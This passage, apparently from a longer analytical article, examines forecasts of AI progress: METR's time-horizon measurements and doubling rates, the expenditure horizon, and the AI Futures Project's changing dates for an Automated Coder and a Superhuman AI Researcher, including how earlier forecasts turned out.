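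METR's result doesn't contradict them, because it is about how fast models improve, while their argument is mainly about how fast the effects arrive. The two views conflict more directly over AI laboratories, where a company can change its working habits within weeks and agents can run small experiments without anyone's permission. Organisational delays probably slow the effects less there than in a hospital.

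Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that a program can check and on open-ended work. If the gap is widening, a doubled pace on Anthropic's index could mean much less for the parts of research that depend on judgement. Agents' rapid progress on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index is evidence against this view, but those projects come with a client's brief, while in AI research someone still has to decide what is worth trying.

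## Forecasts drawn from the trend

In METR's latest figures, Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling every 3.6 months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long. Two doublings multiply a horizon by 4 and three by 8, so a 6.2-fold increase takes about 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months at that rate. In general, the time to reach a target length is the doubling time multiplied by log2(target length / 27 hours).

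| Task length | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a work week) | 0.6 | 2 months (January 2027) | 4 months (March 2027) |
| 167 hours (a work month) | 2.6 | 9–10 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 44 months (mid-2030) |

The forecasts depend more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If the true horizon in November was 13.5 hours instead of 27, every date in the faster column would be one doubling time, or 3.6 months, later. Using METR's original doubling time of seven months delays the date at which the horizon reaches a work year by almost two years.

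These dates are meaningful only if growth continues on tasks longer than any people have been timed on, and if such tasks exist in the form METR tests. Few year-long projects are self-contained, need no colleagues and end in a result that a program can score. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), expects horizons to lose much of their meaning once models succeed at 80% of one-month tasks, because they will be less useful for predicting what an AI can do in practice. Even if the dates are right, they are only for when models reach 50% success on tidy software tasks.

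These forecasts assume that time horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate. METR fitted several curves to the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so it is impossible to tell from that part alone where growth will level off.

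### Why growth could be faster than exponential

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and soon takes over its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, time horizons grow faster than exponentially, partly because each further doubling should need fewer new skills. Someone who can finish a one-month project can already plan, keep notes and recognise when an approach has failed, and a two-month project requires little else. An agent that had learned all of these skills could in principle work on a task of any length.

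If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a work month less than a month earlier than on the steady trend. It reaches a work year after 17 months instead of 22. The doubling times add up to 36 months (3.6 / 0.1), so the horizon would be infinite by late 2029. Under steady exponential growth, it would never become infinite. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last instead, the horizon would reach a work year after 29 months.

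Greenblatt agreed that this effect would eventually matter but doubted it would matter much before models succeed at 80% of one-month tasks. A plain exponential still fitted the data well after many doublings. He also thought that people need different skills for a project of several months than for a day's or a week's work, but few new skills to go from months to years. He expected AI to reach the point where longer tasks require few new skills later than people do. He gave a 10–15% chance that the effect would make doublings twice as fast as he expected before the one-month mark, and said Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%.

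AI's help with AI research could also shorten later doublings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. But METR measured the 3.6-month doubling time on models that companies had already built with AI's help, so halving it would count that help twice. Only a further speed-up would make the dates in the table too late.

### Why growth could slow down

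Companies have improved their models partly by using more computing power, and they can't keep multiplying their spending forever. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected growth in computing power to start slowing in about four years. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, models would reach the work-year mark before then. If they double every seven months, models would still be short of that mark when the slowdown began, and it would take them even longer to get there.

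Reinforcement learning could run into limits sooner, once it takes up a large part of computing budgets. Greenblatt said its returns may also diminish if pretraining doesn't improve. He thought GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model, which suggested that OpenAI expected weak returns from pretraining. Claude Mythos Preview, apparently a much larger model, has since shown that companies can still gain from scale.

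Agents may also become able to do long tasks before it makes financial sense to use them. To study this, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents are cheaper than people only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's test of the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as they can. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps.

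METR estimated that people need about 16 hours to gain each one percent in speed, which costs around $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, which would have cost roughly $3,750 in human work. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

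METR calls its estimate of the cost of human labor very uncertain, and newer models may do better. The test still shows how a success rate can mislead, because an agent that makes useful progress on a small budget may make little more on a large one. If that pattern persists, a model could reach a one-month time horizon while people remain cheaper for many month-long projects.

### Starting from 80% success or from real work

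A company that can't check every result needs a success rate above 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success probably has a horizon of only 2.7 to 6.8 hours at 80%. Forecasts can also start from OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks. A curve drawn through them puts the 50% horizon at 2 hours 13 minutes in October, with the horizon doubling about every five months.

| Starting point | Doubling time | 40-hour task | 167-hour task | 2,000-hour task |
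|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 3.6 months | 2 months | 9–10 months | 22 months |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 3.6 months | 9–14 months | 17–21 months | 30–34 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | 5 months | 21 months | 31 months | 49 months |

Requiring 80% success delays every forecast date by 7 to 12 months. Using OpenAI's tasks delays the forecast date for tasks that take a work month from September 2027 to the spring of 2029. Some of that delay may only reflect differences in how OpenAI and METR estimate task lengths.

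The forecast does not hold for OpenAI's tasks at 80% success. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which means one doubling every 19 months. At that pace, agents would need almost 15 years to reach the work month. If the 80% horizon instead doubled every five months, like the 50% horizon, they would need under four. Both calculations take a curve drawn through two success rates and extrapolate it far beyond the tasks it came from. Naam is right that this evidence does not support a confident forecast of year-long tasks in 2027, but it does not support a confident forecast of 2041 either.

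### Turning a horizon into a date for automated coding

Forecasting when AI will automate coding also requires deciding what time horizon is long enough. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets this threshold for the Automated Coder milestone, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The original version of the model takes a required time horizon and calculates how much "effective compute" an AI would need to reach it. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in methods, so a method that halves the computing power needed counts the same as doubling the number of chips. The model then projects effective compute from assumptions about chips, human researchers and AI's contribution to research. The forecast arrival date of the Automated Coder is when projected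 effective compute reaches the required level.

The requirement for an Automated Coder is an 80% horizon measured in years of human work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered it from three years to one. Such a long horizon makes sense because an Automated Coder has to do everything a company's engineers do, including projects that take many months in messy code, and an AI that succeeds at METR's tidier tasks may not be able to do that.

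Lowering the required horizon from three years to one brings the date forward by less than six months. From an 80% horizon of 2.7 to 6.8 hours, a steady 3.6-month doubling reaches one year in mid-2029. The assumed shape of growth matters far more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one setting, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move the model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note offers a simpler model, with 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33. This simpler model predicts that nearly all of AI research will be automated by around 2032, which is a harder milestone than automating coding, and the prediction predates this autumn's evidence.

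By August 2026 the forecasters had come to see the time horizon as a weak basis for the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup.

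Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The doubling time is the most doubtful of these estimates. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the Automated Coder would arrive around November 2027.

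The model also has a version that extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The three versions gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for confidence. He had guessed the inputs to all of them himself, however, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. Their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder in August were much further apart:

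| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

### The November 2026 update

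Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

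Their reasoning begins with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the change. They take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive:

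| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

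Several of these methods use Anthropic's own reports or METR's estimate of the company's pace. An error in those figures would shift several dates at once, so the methods' agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR would not have been surprised if the pace had risen only 1.3-fold. In that case, with the same 80% share, AI would have contributed a factor of about 1.2, which is far easier to reconcile with the August forecasts.

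The February date needs particular caution. When an observation falls in the most extreme 4% of a model's predictions, progress may be faster than expected, but the observation or the model could also be wrong. Keeping only the runs that match the observation assumes that both it and the model's structure are right. Lifland and colleagues found that the date moved later when they also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold effect in May. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

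Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility among several.

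### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month, if their results carried over to real work. The best model in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached about 8 hours by November 2026. METR's figure of 27 hours is more than three times as long, about a year ahead of schedule. The horizon would now reach one month by March 2030 unless growth slowed to one doubling every 15 months. It is still unclear whether the results carry over to real work, since agents at OpenAI fail most tasks of half a day to a day.

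*AI 2027* described faster progress than its writers expected. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the group's forecasts had been later than 2027 from the start. At the end of 2025 the group pushed them back further. Its new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. METR's assessment has since cast doubt on that assumption.

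At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 in April 2026 and to November 2027 in August. Because the date shifted by two years in about eight months, it is too unstable to justify planning around a particular month.

The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also grades the scenario itself, and estimates that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario was right to make coding automation the main theme of early 2026, and about right on how far Chinese companies would trail. It was wrong that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, and too optimistic about security at the leading company. Its biggest miss was on a survey measure of public attention to AI. In November the group calculated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Events can be ahead on that measure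 and behind on others, but one estimate of one company's pace isn't enough to tell which is more typical.

The scenario's time horizons now look much too long. Naam points out that by 2027 its agents complete tasks that take people years. If the 80% horizon of real agents is now 2.7 to 6.8 hours, that horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach even one year by the end of 2027.

Greenblatt made his forecast in August 2025, after GPT-5 disappointed him. He had thought models might reach an 8-hour horizon by then, but METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. He lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and predicted that horizons would double roughly every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's original figure, that rate gives about 16 hours for November 2026. Starting from METR's later figure of 3 hours 34 minutes for the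 same model, it gives 24 hours, close to the 27 hours METR reported.

That match is partly luck, because METR's newest tasks seem to be harder for their length than its old ones. The change of tasks has also made another forecast hard to judge. In March 2026 a METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year was no longer plausible, and guessed that it would be over 100 hours. The 24-hour forecast now looks much better than the newer one when horizons are measured on the new tasks. Nobody can tell whether the same is true on the old tasks, and the post had predicted that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to find out.

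Greenblatt also gave a 25% chance that models would succeed at 80% of one-month tasks by the start of 2028. On the current trend, models would reach that level between the spring and autumn of that year, so his doubts still look reasonable. He did worse on the pace of research. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project derives from METR's assessment. If the 1.7 estimate is right, someone could have forecast time horizons almost perfectly and still been badly wrong about how much AI would speed up research.
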